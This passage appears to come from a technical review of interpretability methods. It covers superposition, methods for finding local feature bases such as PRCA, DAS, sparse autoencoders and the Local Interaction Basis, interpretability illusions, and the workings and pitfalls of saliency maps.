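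Finding the individual directions is a separate problem. In this example the active data do reveal them, because the points (fur, ears) fill a square whose sides run along the two feature directions. PCA misses the square because it uses only variances and covariances, which don't capture it. Shi and colleagues similarly distinguish reading a feature's value using a known direction from identifying an unknown direction. They review evidence that the same gap appears with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break activations down into many rarely active directions. In some experiments, separate training runs recovered the same subspace but found different directions within it.

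### When overlap helps

In the discussion so far, overlap between active features has been harmful, and training reduces it where possible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* takes the standard view that the more positive the dot product of two directions, the more likely it is to corrupt the readout. The main exception is the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, where positive overlap between related words often improves the readouts.

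The simplest case is two words that always appear together. A network can store both in one dimension instead of two, giving each the direction 1/√2. The readout of the first word is then f₁/2 + f₂/2, which equals f₁ because the two values are always the same. The readout is correct even though half of it is interference from the second word. If the first word ever appears alone, however, its readout is only 0.5.

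To study less perfect correlations, Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in their Wikipedia dataset, leaving out very common ones such as "the". They cut the text into blocks of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and recorded which of these words appeared in each block as a list of zeros and ones. This gave about 1.6 million lists for training. The network was the same kind of autoencoder as before, with a ReLU at the end. Each word is a feature, so the features are known, but their correlations come from real text.

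Positive overlap was more common with a tight bottleneck, where h has few dimensions compared with the number of features. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by topic, such as sport or science, and with 800 the clusters were weaker. Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights during training, also made positive overlap more common and brought the clusters back.

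The penalty encourages overlap because separate directions require a larger sum of squared weights. If each of 10,000 words had a direction of length 1, the sum would be 10,000. If the network instead projected the data onto its 200 most important dimensions, as PCA would, the sum would be only 200. The average word on its own would then produce a readout of 0.02, and nearly all of the correct value would have to come from other words in the passage. This works only to the extent that a few hundred dimensions capture most of the variation in the text.

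The clusters are suggestive at best, because they come from a method that flattens the directions into a two-dimensional map. The readouts of individual words are better evidence. The word "Christmas" on its own gives a readout of about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the test passages that contain it, the other words bring the readout closer to 1. When words such as "December" appear without "Christmas", a negative bias and the ReLU usually keep the output at zero. "Beatles" has almost no readout on its own, yet the network reconstructs it fairly well in context.

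This is a direct problem for local non-superposition. In a neighbourhood of passages about winter holidays, "December" and "Christmas" are active together, and their directions overlap. Narrowing the neighbourhood doesn't remove the overlap. If every selected passage contains "December", it adds the same amount to "Christmas" each time, and a researcher could easily mistake that amount for a bias.

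But overlap of this kind doesn't affect all words equally. In one network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a purely linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to a moderate standard. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder, which is consistent with the network using its ReLU to filter out interference. Overlap also depends on the number of dimensions. As they increased it, the directions for the months of the year moved towards right angles, so the months would nearly have a local basis at the larger size. The directions for Roman numerals still overlapped, so the numerals would not have one.

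In experiments on artificial data with twelve "months", the network's arrangement of the months again depended on how many dimensions it had. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the months in a circle, so that neighbouring months overlapped positively. With six to ten, it stored them in opposite pairs and relied on the ReLU. With twelve, each month had its own dimension.

These results don't contradict the experiment with two sets of ten, because the data and the amount of room are different. In that experiment, the features in a set switch on together but have independent sizes, so the size of the ears feature doesn't determine the size of the fur feature. Keeping only the sum of the set would lose every difference between its features, and the network had enough dimensions to avoid this. Words in a passage are either present or absent, and related words are good evidence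 for each other. Shi and colleagues conclude from both sets of experiments that the layout depends on the data and the training objective, not on correlation alone. Prieto and colleagues reproduced the clusters and circles in a small transformer, but they don't fully explain when helpful overlap prevails, and their main networks are far simpler than a language model.

A weaker version of the assumption still holds: the active features' directions don't need to be at right angles, as long as none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose "December" has the direction (1, 0), "Christmas" has (0.6, 0.8), and both words are present, so h = (1.6, 0.8). Taking the dot product of h with each direction gives 1.6 for both words, which is too high. But the second entry of h comes only from "Christmas", so dividing it by 0.8 gives the correct value, 1. Subtracting 0.6 from the first entry then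 gives 1 for "December". This can work in practice too. In the Wikipedia experiment, a separately trained linear decoder explained 98% of the months' variance even though no two months were at right angles.

The correction has two drawbacks. It makes the readout more sensitive to everything else in h, by a factor of 1.25 when the overlap is 0.6 and about 3.2 when it is 0.95. It also requires the researcher to know the overlapping directions already, and PCA can't find them because its directions are always at right angles to each other.

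### Two bases for the same activations

Even if we know every feature direction, it may be unclear which of them belong in the basis. For example, a language model might have features for 1,000 animals, all stored in a 50-dimensional subspace. The subspace also has 50 directions for attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal's direction is a weighted sum of them. Some parts of the model read the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read the "furriness" direction, for example to predict whether an animal might trigger someone's allergy. Both kinds of direction are features by any ordinary standard, because the model uses them and can read them with a dot product.

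A version with two attributes shows the difficulty. Let the directions for size, furriness and bear be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). When the model represents a bear, h = (0.6, 0.8). We can describe this as "bear = 1" or as "size = 0.6 and furriness = 0.8", and each description accounts for all of h. If we include all three features at these values, the sum is (1.2, 1.6), twice h. Halving every value fixes the sum, but bear is then 0.5, while the part of the model that reads the bear direction receives 1.

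Neither the animal basis nor the attribute basis is simplest for the whole model. If the features are animals, looking up a fact about elephants involves one feature, but anything that depends on furriness involves up to 1,000. If the features are attributes, furriness is one feature, but looking up the elephant fact involves 50. Orthogonality is a reason to choose the attributes, since 1,000 animal directions can't all be at right angles in 50 dimensions, but the animals are sparser, since a typical text mentions only a few.

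Either basis can look like the obvious one, depending on the choice of neighbourhood. On texts where elephants are the only animals, a single direction describes everything in the subspace. Furriness is always the same multiple of "elephant", so a researcher would have no reason to suspect that the model uses furriness separately. On texts about many different animals, the activations fill all 50 dimensions, and the attributes look like the natural description.

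Describing the model only in terms of attributes makes a simple lookup appear as 50 separate connections and hides the fact that they always work together. This is a reason to count animals as features too. One could object that only the attributes are real features and "elephant" is just a name for a common combination of them, because the model can't represent an elephant without also representing its usual size and furriness. Giving each animal some extra dimensions for its own label wouldn't obviously answer this objection, since the animal's direction would still contribute to every attribute readout.

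The example is hypothetical, and how often real models store features this way is an open question. If they do, a researcher can't tell from activations alone which basis is right, however carefully they choose the neighbourhood. The difference is in the weights applied to those activations, some of which pick out "elephant" and others "furriness".

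## Finding a local basis in a trained network

Activations alone don't determine which directions to use, so most methods for finding a local basis add another criterion: how much an output depends on a direction, what happens when a direction changes, how few directions each input needs, or which directions the next layer responds to. These criteria can select different directions in the same layer, and each method makes its own assumption about overlap between features.

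### Directions that contribute to one prediction

PCA finds directions along which activations vary a lot, but some of those directions may not affect the output. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) replaces variance with relevance, the share of an output credited to a direction.

They begin with an existing attribution technique, which divides a score, such as an image classifier's score for "basketball", among the activations a in one layer. If activation aⱼ receives the share Rⱼ, they set cⱼ = Rⱼ/aⱼ, or 0 if the neuron is inactive. The vector c describes how the output responds to each activation. The relevance of a unit direction u on one image is then

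R(u) = (u·a)(u·c)

A direction's relevance is large when the image activates the direction and the output responds to it. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the direction with the highest average relevance over images of one class. The calculation is the same as for PCA, except that it multiplies activations by responses instead of by each other. If PRCA is used to find several directions, they must be at right angles to each other.

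On animal pictures in the four-feature network, PCA couldn't isolate fur. Suppose again that fur and ears are both on, with independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that we want to explain the fur output. Only the first neuron affects this output, so the response is c = (1, 0) on every image. PCA without centring returns a direction 45° from fur, halfway to ears. PRCA returns one 22.5° from fur, because when the response is constant, the best direction lies halfway in angle between the average activation and the response.

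PRCA finds a direction that is closer to fur but still mixes in some ears. This direction has an average relevance of 0.60, although the fur output averages only 0.50. The remaining direction accounts for the difference, with a relevance of −0.10. That negative relevance comes entirely from the choice of axes, since ears have no effect on the fur output here, but a researcher might mistake it for evidence against fur.

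To test PRCA, Chormai and colleagues collected 10,000 activation vectors for each of 50 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They kept one direction per class, used it to rank the patches of each photograph by relevance, and removed the patches in that order. A better ranking makes the class score fall faster, which gives a lower area under the curve. For one version of the classifier VGG16, the area was 5.36 with PRCA, 7.92 with PCA and 9.28 with a random direction. Using the whole layer gave 5.97, so the single PRCA direction ranked the patches slightly better than all the directions together. Chormai and colleagues suggest that PRCA removes signals that count against the class. This needs checking, because negative relevance can also result from the choice of axes, as in the fur example. On another network, ResNet18, PRCA's lead over PCA was much smaller (3.80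 against 3.89, with error bars of up to 0.42).

A class score usually has several causes, and a companion method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), tries to separate them. It divides the activation space into several subspaces at right angles to each other, looking for a division in which each subspace is very relevant on some images and none has much less relevance than the others. It starts from random subspaces and alternates small improvements with steps that restore the right angles. With four subspaces for "basketball", the subspaces corresponded to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. On a version of the patch test adapted to several subspaces, DRSA scored 2.81 for VGG16, compared with 4.07 for random subspaces and 3.20 for the same procedure using activations alone. On a newer network, NFNet-F0, using activations alone did just as well, at 1.96.

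Because the subspaces are orthogonal, their relevances always add up to the total, and no evidence is counted twice. But requiring orthogonality also means assuming local non-superposition. If the directions for the court and the ball are not orthogonal, no division into orthogonal subspaces can give each its true direction.

### Directions that control one prediction

A relevance score estimates what a direction contributes, but changing the activation along that direction and observing what the network does is a more direct test. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses this test to search for directions, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023).

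DAS requires a hypothesis about a variable that the network computes, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence. The search then has four steps:

1. Run the network on two inputs that differ in this variable.
2. Copy the part of the activation that lies in a candidate subspace from one run into the other, and leave everything at right angles to it unchanged.
3. Compare the output with the output that the hypothesis predicts.
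4. Rotate the subspace slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeat over many pairs of inputs.

If the subspace is a single unit direction v, copying from input A into input B changes the activation to

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the fraction of these swaps after which the network's output matches the prediction. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score means every tested intervention has the same effect in the network as in the hypothesised algorithm.

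The original experiments found perfect matches for two variables: whether two items are equal, and whether one word entails another (as "dog" entails "animal"). But closer inspection showed that the subspace for entailment, unlike the one for equality, broke down into parts that represented the identities of the words. So even with a perfect score, it may be unclear which variable is the natural unit, as with the elephant and its attributes.

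Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a successful search more fully in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They applied DAS to GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with whichever of two names hasn't been repeated. They searched the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every component of a transformer reads from and adds to, at a point between the attention heads that signal the positions of the names and the later heads that copy the answer. Swapping the value along one direction in this 768-dimensional vector between prompts with the names in opposite orders made the model choose the wrong name 74.8% of the time, compared with 54.8% when they swapped the entire vector.

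DAS optimises a direction for this effect, so a high score isn't surprising by itself. Two facts make the score more convincing. The test prompts used names and sentence templates absent from training. Makelov and colleagues also calculated, without DAS, the direction that most strongly shifts the later heads' attention from one name to the other. Its dot product with the DAS direction was 0.78, whereas two random directions in this space typically overlap by about 0.03.

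DAS originally required the researcher to choose the number of dimensions in the subspace by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a variant that learns this number along with the subspace's orientation.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the hypothesis behind DAS, which is that some transformation of the activation separates it into orthogonal subspaces, one for each variable and one for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. If features overlap, swapping one can also change the readouts of others. In the four-feature network, suppose we have found the fur direction using animal pictures and want to remove the fur from a picture with fur = 1. If we copy the value from another animal picture with fur = 0, the first neuron becomes 0 and the swap works. If we copy it from a building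 with window = 0.7, the first neuron becomes −0.7. The fur readout is now 0, as intended, but we have also added a window.

### Dictionaries trained on one domain

Dictionary learning can find more directions than the activation space has dimensions, and the directions don't have to be at right angles to each other. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large list, and its training penalises using many directions at once. Researchers usually train these dictionaries on a broad mixture of text, but to explain behaviour in one field, they can train a dictionary on text from that field alone.

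O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained sparse autoencoders on activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2 models, using 195,000 clinical questions and answers. These medical autoencoders explained up to 20% more of the variance in the activations than autoencoders trained on broad data. They also preserved more of the models' predictive performance when their reconstructions replaced the original activations.

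O'Neill and colleagues explain the improvement by the limited size of the dictionary. Suppose a feature for interactions between drugs is active on 1 in 100,000 tokens of general text but on 1 in 1,000 tokens of medical text. Including a direction for it reduces the average reconstruction error 100 times as much on medical text as on general text. Training on general text will probably fill the dictionary's limited space with more common features, while training on medical text leaves room for this one. They also found that less of the medical dictionaries' remaining error was linear, meaning structure that further directions might capture. They suggest that researchers may need to reconsider their preference for ever larger general-purpose dictionaries.

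The 20% gain is the largest reported, and better reconstruction doesn't show that each direction matches a feature the model uses. Still, this approach makes the weakest assumption about overlap of any method here. It relies on few features being active at once, but they can lie at any angle to each other.

A dictionary trained on a narrow domain can leave out features that share its space, just as a local basis can. Suppose training on animal pictures in the four-feature network gives a dictionary with directions only for fur and ears. Sparse autoencoders normally allow only non-negative weights, so this dictionary can't reconstruct a picture of a building, and the researcher would see a large error. But it perfectly reconstructs a picture in which a window cancels part of the fur. Measuring reconstruction error on new inputs is therefore useful, but it can fail to reveal a missing feature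 when the input also contains features in the dictionary.

### The Local Interaction Basis

The methods so far are local because they study one behaviour or one domain. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) use "local" differently. Their method finds a basis for each layer from that layer's effect on the next, but over the whole dataset. They wanted to know whether a suitable rotation could make a network understandable without needing superposition, so they assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions.

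Their construction has two stages. They first apply PCA to each layer's activations, remove directions with almost no variance, and rescale each of the rest to a variance of 1. Then, working backwards from the output, they compute the Jacobian from each layer to the next on every input. They stack these Jacobians into one table and apply singular value decomposition. This finds the direction in the earlier layer with the greatest total effect on the later one, then the direction at right angles to it with the greatest remaining effect, and so on. They drop directions with no effect and scale the others by importance.

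This removes directions that vary a lot but have no effect on later layers, which PCA would keep. The second stage should also reduce the number of connections between layers. These directions give the sparsest possible connections for a single input, but Bushnaq and colleagues call the stacked version for a whole dataset a guess and haven't proved that it always gives the sparsest connections.

They tested the basis by drawing a graph of the connections between adjacent layers and deleting as many weak connections as possible without harming performance. The first test used five small transformers trained on addition modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113). Networks usually solve this task by representing the numbers as waves of several frequencies. Across all five networks, the PCA bases for the middle layer contained about 14 directions with no apparent relevance to the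 output, while the new bases contained 3. The new basis needed fewer connections through the attention layer in all five networks, but in only three through the next layer. Its directions were not consistently better than PCA's at isolating single frequencies.

The results were clearer for small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of six kinds of animals and four kinds of vehicles. In all five networks, the new basis needed fewer connections than PCA between every pair of layers. One network stayed within 0.1 percentage points of its original accuracy with 25 connections per pair of layers. In the new basis, a single direction in each layer also captured the distinction between animals and vehicles, whereas PCA spread it over several.

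Bushnaq and colleagues checked this interpretation by setting the direction to its average value for animals or for vehicles, according to each image's true label. If the direction represents the distinction between animals and vehicles, this correction should improve accuracy, which rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is better evidence for the interpretation than looking at example images, because it tested a prediction that could have failed.

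The method then failed on two language models: TinyStories-1M, with about a million weights, and GPT-2 small, with 85 million. In GPT-2 small, the researchers could delete 80% to 95% of the connections with limited loss of performance, but PCA did almost as well. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others had no clear meaning. In TinyStories-1M, the new basis was consistently sparser than PCA in the attention and other main processing layers, but its directions were no easier to interpret.

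### Why a basis can't list features in superposition

Bushnaq and colleagues speculate that the method failed because language models have more features than dimensions. The four-feature network shows why no choice of basis can get around this. Its activation is h = (fur − window, ears − door). A coordinate in any new basis is a weighted sum of these two numbers, so with weights α and β it equals

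α·fur + β·ears − α·window − β·door

A coordinate that responds to fur must have a nonzero α, but then it also responds to window. Changing β doesn't help, and neither does dropping the requirement that the coordinates be at right angles. The same applies to PCA, the Local Interaction Basis and every other method that describes h by two linear coordinates.

A basis for m dimensions has m coordinates, so at most m features can each have a coordinate that responds to that feature alone. In a layer with 768 dimensions and 100,000 features, fewer than 1% of the features could have one. The basis still describes every activation exactly, but it can't list the features one by one. A sparse autoencoder can, because it can use more directions than dimensions, such as four directions in two dimensions, and a nonlinear function determines which of them are active, as the ReLU does for fur and window.

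This limit applies to all the inputs taken together. Animal pictures activate only two features, so two coordinates are enough for them. PRCA and DAS can therefore succeed on a narrow task in a network where a basis for the whole dataset fails.

The failure on language models fits this account but doesn't prove it. The guess about how to combine the Jacobians may also have been wrong, or the researchers may have used too little data, since they collected Jacobians from only 500 text sequences for GPT-2 small. They noted that sparse autoencoders already gave more interpretable features, and hoped to extend their own method to more directions than dimensions. Attribution graphs likewise rely on large dictionaries, often from transcoders, which are trained to approximate one of the network's layers.

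### Control through a dormant pathway

Suppose that DAS finds a direction and that swapping it changes the behaviour exactly as predicted. The network may still not use that direction. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has one input x, three hidden neurons and one output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The network copies its input x to its output through the third neuron. The first neuron also carries x, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it is disconnected from the output. The second neuron is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but its value is always zero.

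Take x = 1, so h = (1, 0, 1) and y = 1. We want to copy in the value from a second run with x = 5, where h = (5, 0, 5). If we swap only the third neuron, h becomes (1, 0, 5) and y becomes 5, as expected. Now swap along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead, which combines the disconnected neuron with the dormant one. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along v, so we add

(4/√2)·(1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0)

The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This swap works just as well as swapping the third neuron, although neither neuron in v normally carries the signal to the output. The first neuron supplied the information that x had changed, and the swap wrote it into the second, which passed it on to the output. No input can produce (3, 2, 1), because for every input the second neuron is zero and the other two are equal.

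Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. Besides attention heads, each layer of a transformer contains a block called an MLP, which processes one token at a time. In this model, the block computes 3,072 hidden activations and multiplies them by a table of weights to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations therefore have no effect on the block's output. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to indirect object identification, but DAS still found a direction in it that seemed to carry the order of the names.

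The table compares this direction with the one that DAS found in the residual stream. The middle column shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 0% the swap had no effect on average, and above 100% the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
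| The same, without the part that has no effect on the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP's hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that has no influence of its own, and swapping everything has no useful effect. In the residual stream, all three swaps work. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, which the MLP can't have learned during training.

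They found the same thing with facts. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, they could make "The Eiffel Tower is in" continue with "Rome" by swapping a single direction in an MLP, and the effect again disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. This helps explain why a technique for editing facts in a model's weights often succeeds even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. An edit can activate a dormant pathway, so its success doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

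### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the researchers behind DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these results as facts about how networks spread information across neurons. They see nothing suspicious about a useful direction with a disconnected part, because activations naturally vary in many directions, including ones that the next layer ignores.

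They support this with the three-neuron network. Changes along (1, 0, 0) or (0, −1, 2) don't affect its output, since 2·(−1) + 1·2 = 0. The third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), can therefore be split into a part that has no effect on the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping only the remaining part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. So the third neuron's direction, which everyone agrees is genuine, fails the same check as the MLP direction.

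The same calculation for the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives 2.6, so the genuine direction does even worse. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the remaining part to length 1, which they say makes the apparent illusion larger. In this network, rescaling makes it smaller, because both directions reduce to (0, 2, 1)/√5 and swapping along that direction gives the full output of 5. The check therefore can't tell a genuine direction from a misleading one here, with or without rescaling.

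That is a weakness of the example more than of the experiment on GPT-2. The small network has only one output, so every direction has the same remaining part after rescaling, whereas GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs. Swapping all the hidden neurons at once in the small network changes the output to 5, because those neurons carry the signal. The same swap in GPT-2's MLP slightly raised the model's confidence in the correct name.

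Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. In their work on Alpaca, a larger language model, DAS typically reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a single component that consistently removes half of the model's preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

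The deeper disagreement is about what counts as a part of the network. The MLP might contain two signals about the order of the names that normally cancel out, and the swap might change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible, and that in their three-neuron example, rotating the hidden layer makes the misleading direction look like the genuine one. But they expect a misleading direction in every MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs contained signals for the task that cancel out. The result for random weights is further evidence that cancellation is an unlikely explanation for most cases, though it can't be ruled out for any particular one.

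A successful swap shows that a direction can control a behaviour, but not that the network normally uses that direction. The best check is to swap the whole component as well. The result is suspect if the single direction has a large effect but the whole component has none. Researchers can also test whether the swap produces activations unlike any that occur naturally, as with (3, 2, 1). Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream where possible, because all of a token's information has to pass through it and no earlier component can bypass the swap.

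### A direction with a different meaning on each dataset

Researchers can also misread a direction without intervening on it, if they infer its meaning from too narrow a set of inputs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this problem in BERT, a language model from 2018. To interpret individual neurons in its final layer, they looked at the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly.

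Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of three datasets, but the three meanings were unrelated. In a set of questions from the website Quora, its top sentences asked about the meanings of songs, which suggested that the neuron represented song titles. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking out objects such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

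To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four datasets (the three above and a separate sample of Wikipedia). They gave annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences shared a pattern. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction, and some contained sentences chosen at random. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

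| Source of the ten sentences | Sets where both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% |
| Random directions | 82% |
| Random selection | 14% |

The patterns were real in that the annotators rarely found them in random sentences. But neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets, and random directions appeared just as meaningful as neurons. So a clear pattern in a direction's top sentences is poor evidence that the direction has a special role in the network.

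Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from one cluster of similar sentences. The four datasets also occupy largely separate regions, which a simple linear classifier could tell apart with high accuracy, so the furthest cluster in one dataset can be about a different subject from the furthest cluster in another. Annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since one reported nearly three times as many per direction as another.

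Superposition could also make a neuron seem to represent different things on different datasets. In the four-feature network, the first neuron responds most strongly to the furriest animals on one dataset and to windowless buildings on the other, so a researcher might label it "fur" on the first and "blank walls" on the second. The BERT results don't show that superposition was the cause, because clusters of similar sentences are enough to explain them.

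Some directions do seem to have a meaning that holds across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dataset into five groups according to a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each group. Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall across the groups, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed a steady trend in all four datasets, but that is more than the 0.5% or so expected from the single-dataset rates if the datasets were unrelated. Of the steady trends in the novels, only about 7% were also steady in the other three datasets.

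One recommendation is to test every interpretation on several datasets. For a direction found on medical text, that means checking which legal, fictional or conversational texts also activate it, and looking at the full range of its activations as well as the top examples. Comparing it with random directions shows how meaningful a random direction can appear on a given dataset.

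## Saliency maps: what they compute and how they have been tested

The directions in the previous section lie inside the network. A saliency map instead relates one output directly to the input, scoring each pixel or word by how much it affects the output or contributes to it. These are different quantities, and maps of one often disagree with maps of the other.

### The main kinds of map

Let f(x) be the network's score for one class, such as "dog", and let xᵢ be the value of one pixel in the image x. The gradient map gives each pixel the score

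∂f/∂xᵢ

which is the rate at which the class score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the pixel's value:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Some saliency maps show each pixel's value multiplied by the slope of the class score with respect to that pixel. In a linear network without biases, these products add up to the class score, so each one is a pixel's contribution. In other networks, each product estimates how much the score would fall if the pixel were set to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant.

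Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan avoided that assumption with integrated gradients, which they introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The researcher chooses a baseline x′, an input meant to contain no information, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from x′ to x and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

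Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image, and the integral is the average gradient along the line between them. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so integrated gradients divide the difference between the two scores among the pixels. Completeness holds because each small step along the line changes the score by a sum with one term per pixel, and these changes add up to the whole difference.

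SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value from game theory, is also complete. It starts from a baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and averages each input's effect on the score over every possible order. An image has too many inputs to try every order, so in practice SHAP approximates the average.

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2014) covered one patch of an image at a time with a grey square and recorded how far the class score fell:

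f(x) − f(x with patch i covered)

Bau points out in the course notes *Salience Maps* (2024) that the grey square is arbitrary, since one could blur the patch instead. Covering every location also takes hundreds of runs of the network per image.

Grad-CAM starts from a late layer of an image classifier. Such a layer has many channels, each of which is a coarse grid of activations showing where in the image some pattern occurs. If channel k has activation Aᵏ at each position, Grad-CAM computes

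αₖ = the average over all positions of ∂f/∂Aᵏ

map = ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …)

A Grad-CAM map is bright where channels that raise the class score are active. The ReLU removes positions whose net contribution to the class score is negative. Grad-CAM has no guarantee like completeness, and Bau notes that the case for the method is empirical.

### One input, several answers

Suppose that a network computes an "animal" score from two inputs, fur and ears:

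f = min(1, fur + ears) = 1 − ReLU(1 − fur − ears)

Fur and ears are separate inputs here, so superposition is not involved. The score saturates once fur and ears add up to 1, so more of either has no effect. For example, a picture with fur = 0.75 and ears = 0.5 has a score of 1. The baseline is zero for both inputs.

| Method | Fur | Ears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
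| Occlusion (set one input to zero) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| SHAP | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1 |

The evidence adds up to 1.25, so a small change in either input leaves the score at 1 and the gradient is zero. Integrated gradients average the slope along the whole line, including the part before saturation. The evidence reaches 1 at α = 0.8, so the average slope is 0.8, which gives 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 for fur. For SHAP, fur adds 0.75 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes after ears, for an average of 0.625.

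Each row gives the correct value of a different quantity, so the zeros in the first row are not evidence that the network ignores fur. Occlusion can also produce misleading zeros. If fur and ears were both 1, covering either one alone would leave the score unchanged, so both would get zero, even though covering them together would remove the whole score.

Integrated gradients also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a typical animal picture with fur and ears both at 0.5, its score is already 1, the same as the score of the picture being explained. There is no difference to divide between the inputs, so both get zero. This is correct too, since the picture scores no higher than a typical animal. With the usual black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero, even if it belongs to a black cat that the network has recognised, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

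The straight-line path is also a choice. If we raise fur to its full value and then ears, fur gets 0.75 and ears 0.25, while in the opposite order each gets 0.5. The average of these two routes is the SHAP result. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that every path keeps completeness, and that the only original guarantee at risk is symmetry, which requires equal treatment of interchangeable inputs. The 2017 paper claimed that integrated gradients was the only method with certain properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples, and they give stronger lists of properties that only integrated gradients satisfies. We have a reason to prefer the straight line only if we want those extra properties.

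These disagreements also occur outside toy functions. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend stating the baseline, the path and the other choices behind any published map.

Treating fur and ears as a group removes much of the disagreement. Occluding both lowers the score by 1, and their attributions also add up to 1 under integrated gradients and SHAP. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues for attributing predictions to groups because scores for single features can fail, even on very simple functions, when the features in a group are correlated.

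### What researchers learn from a map

Zeiler and Fergus found that a network's "Pomeranian" score depended heavily on the dog's face, and its "car wheel" score on the large wheel in the picture. Bau says this was surprising at the time because nobody knew whether a classifier would rely on such a small part of an image.

Saliency maps can also show whether a network relies on the relevant part of an image. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, trained a classifier on pairs of photographs in which only one photograph determined the label. Their example pairs an espresso with a baboon, and the correct label is "espresso". This classifier's gradient map highlighted only the espresso. Maps for an untrained network and for one trained on ordinary photographs highlighted both.

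The most valuable thing a saliency map could reveal is that a network relies on an artefact in its data. For example, a cancer classifier might be trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre, where only the centre stamps the time in the corner of each image. The network could learn that the stamp predicts cancer. If a map highlights the corner, the researcher can test this by removing the stamp and running the network again. The test matters more than the map, but the researcher might not have thought of it without the map.

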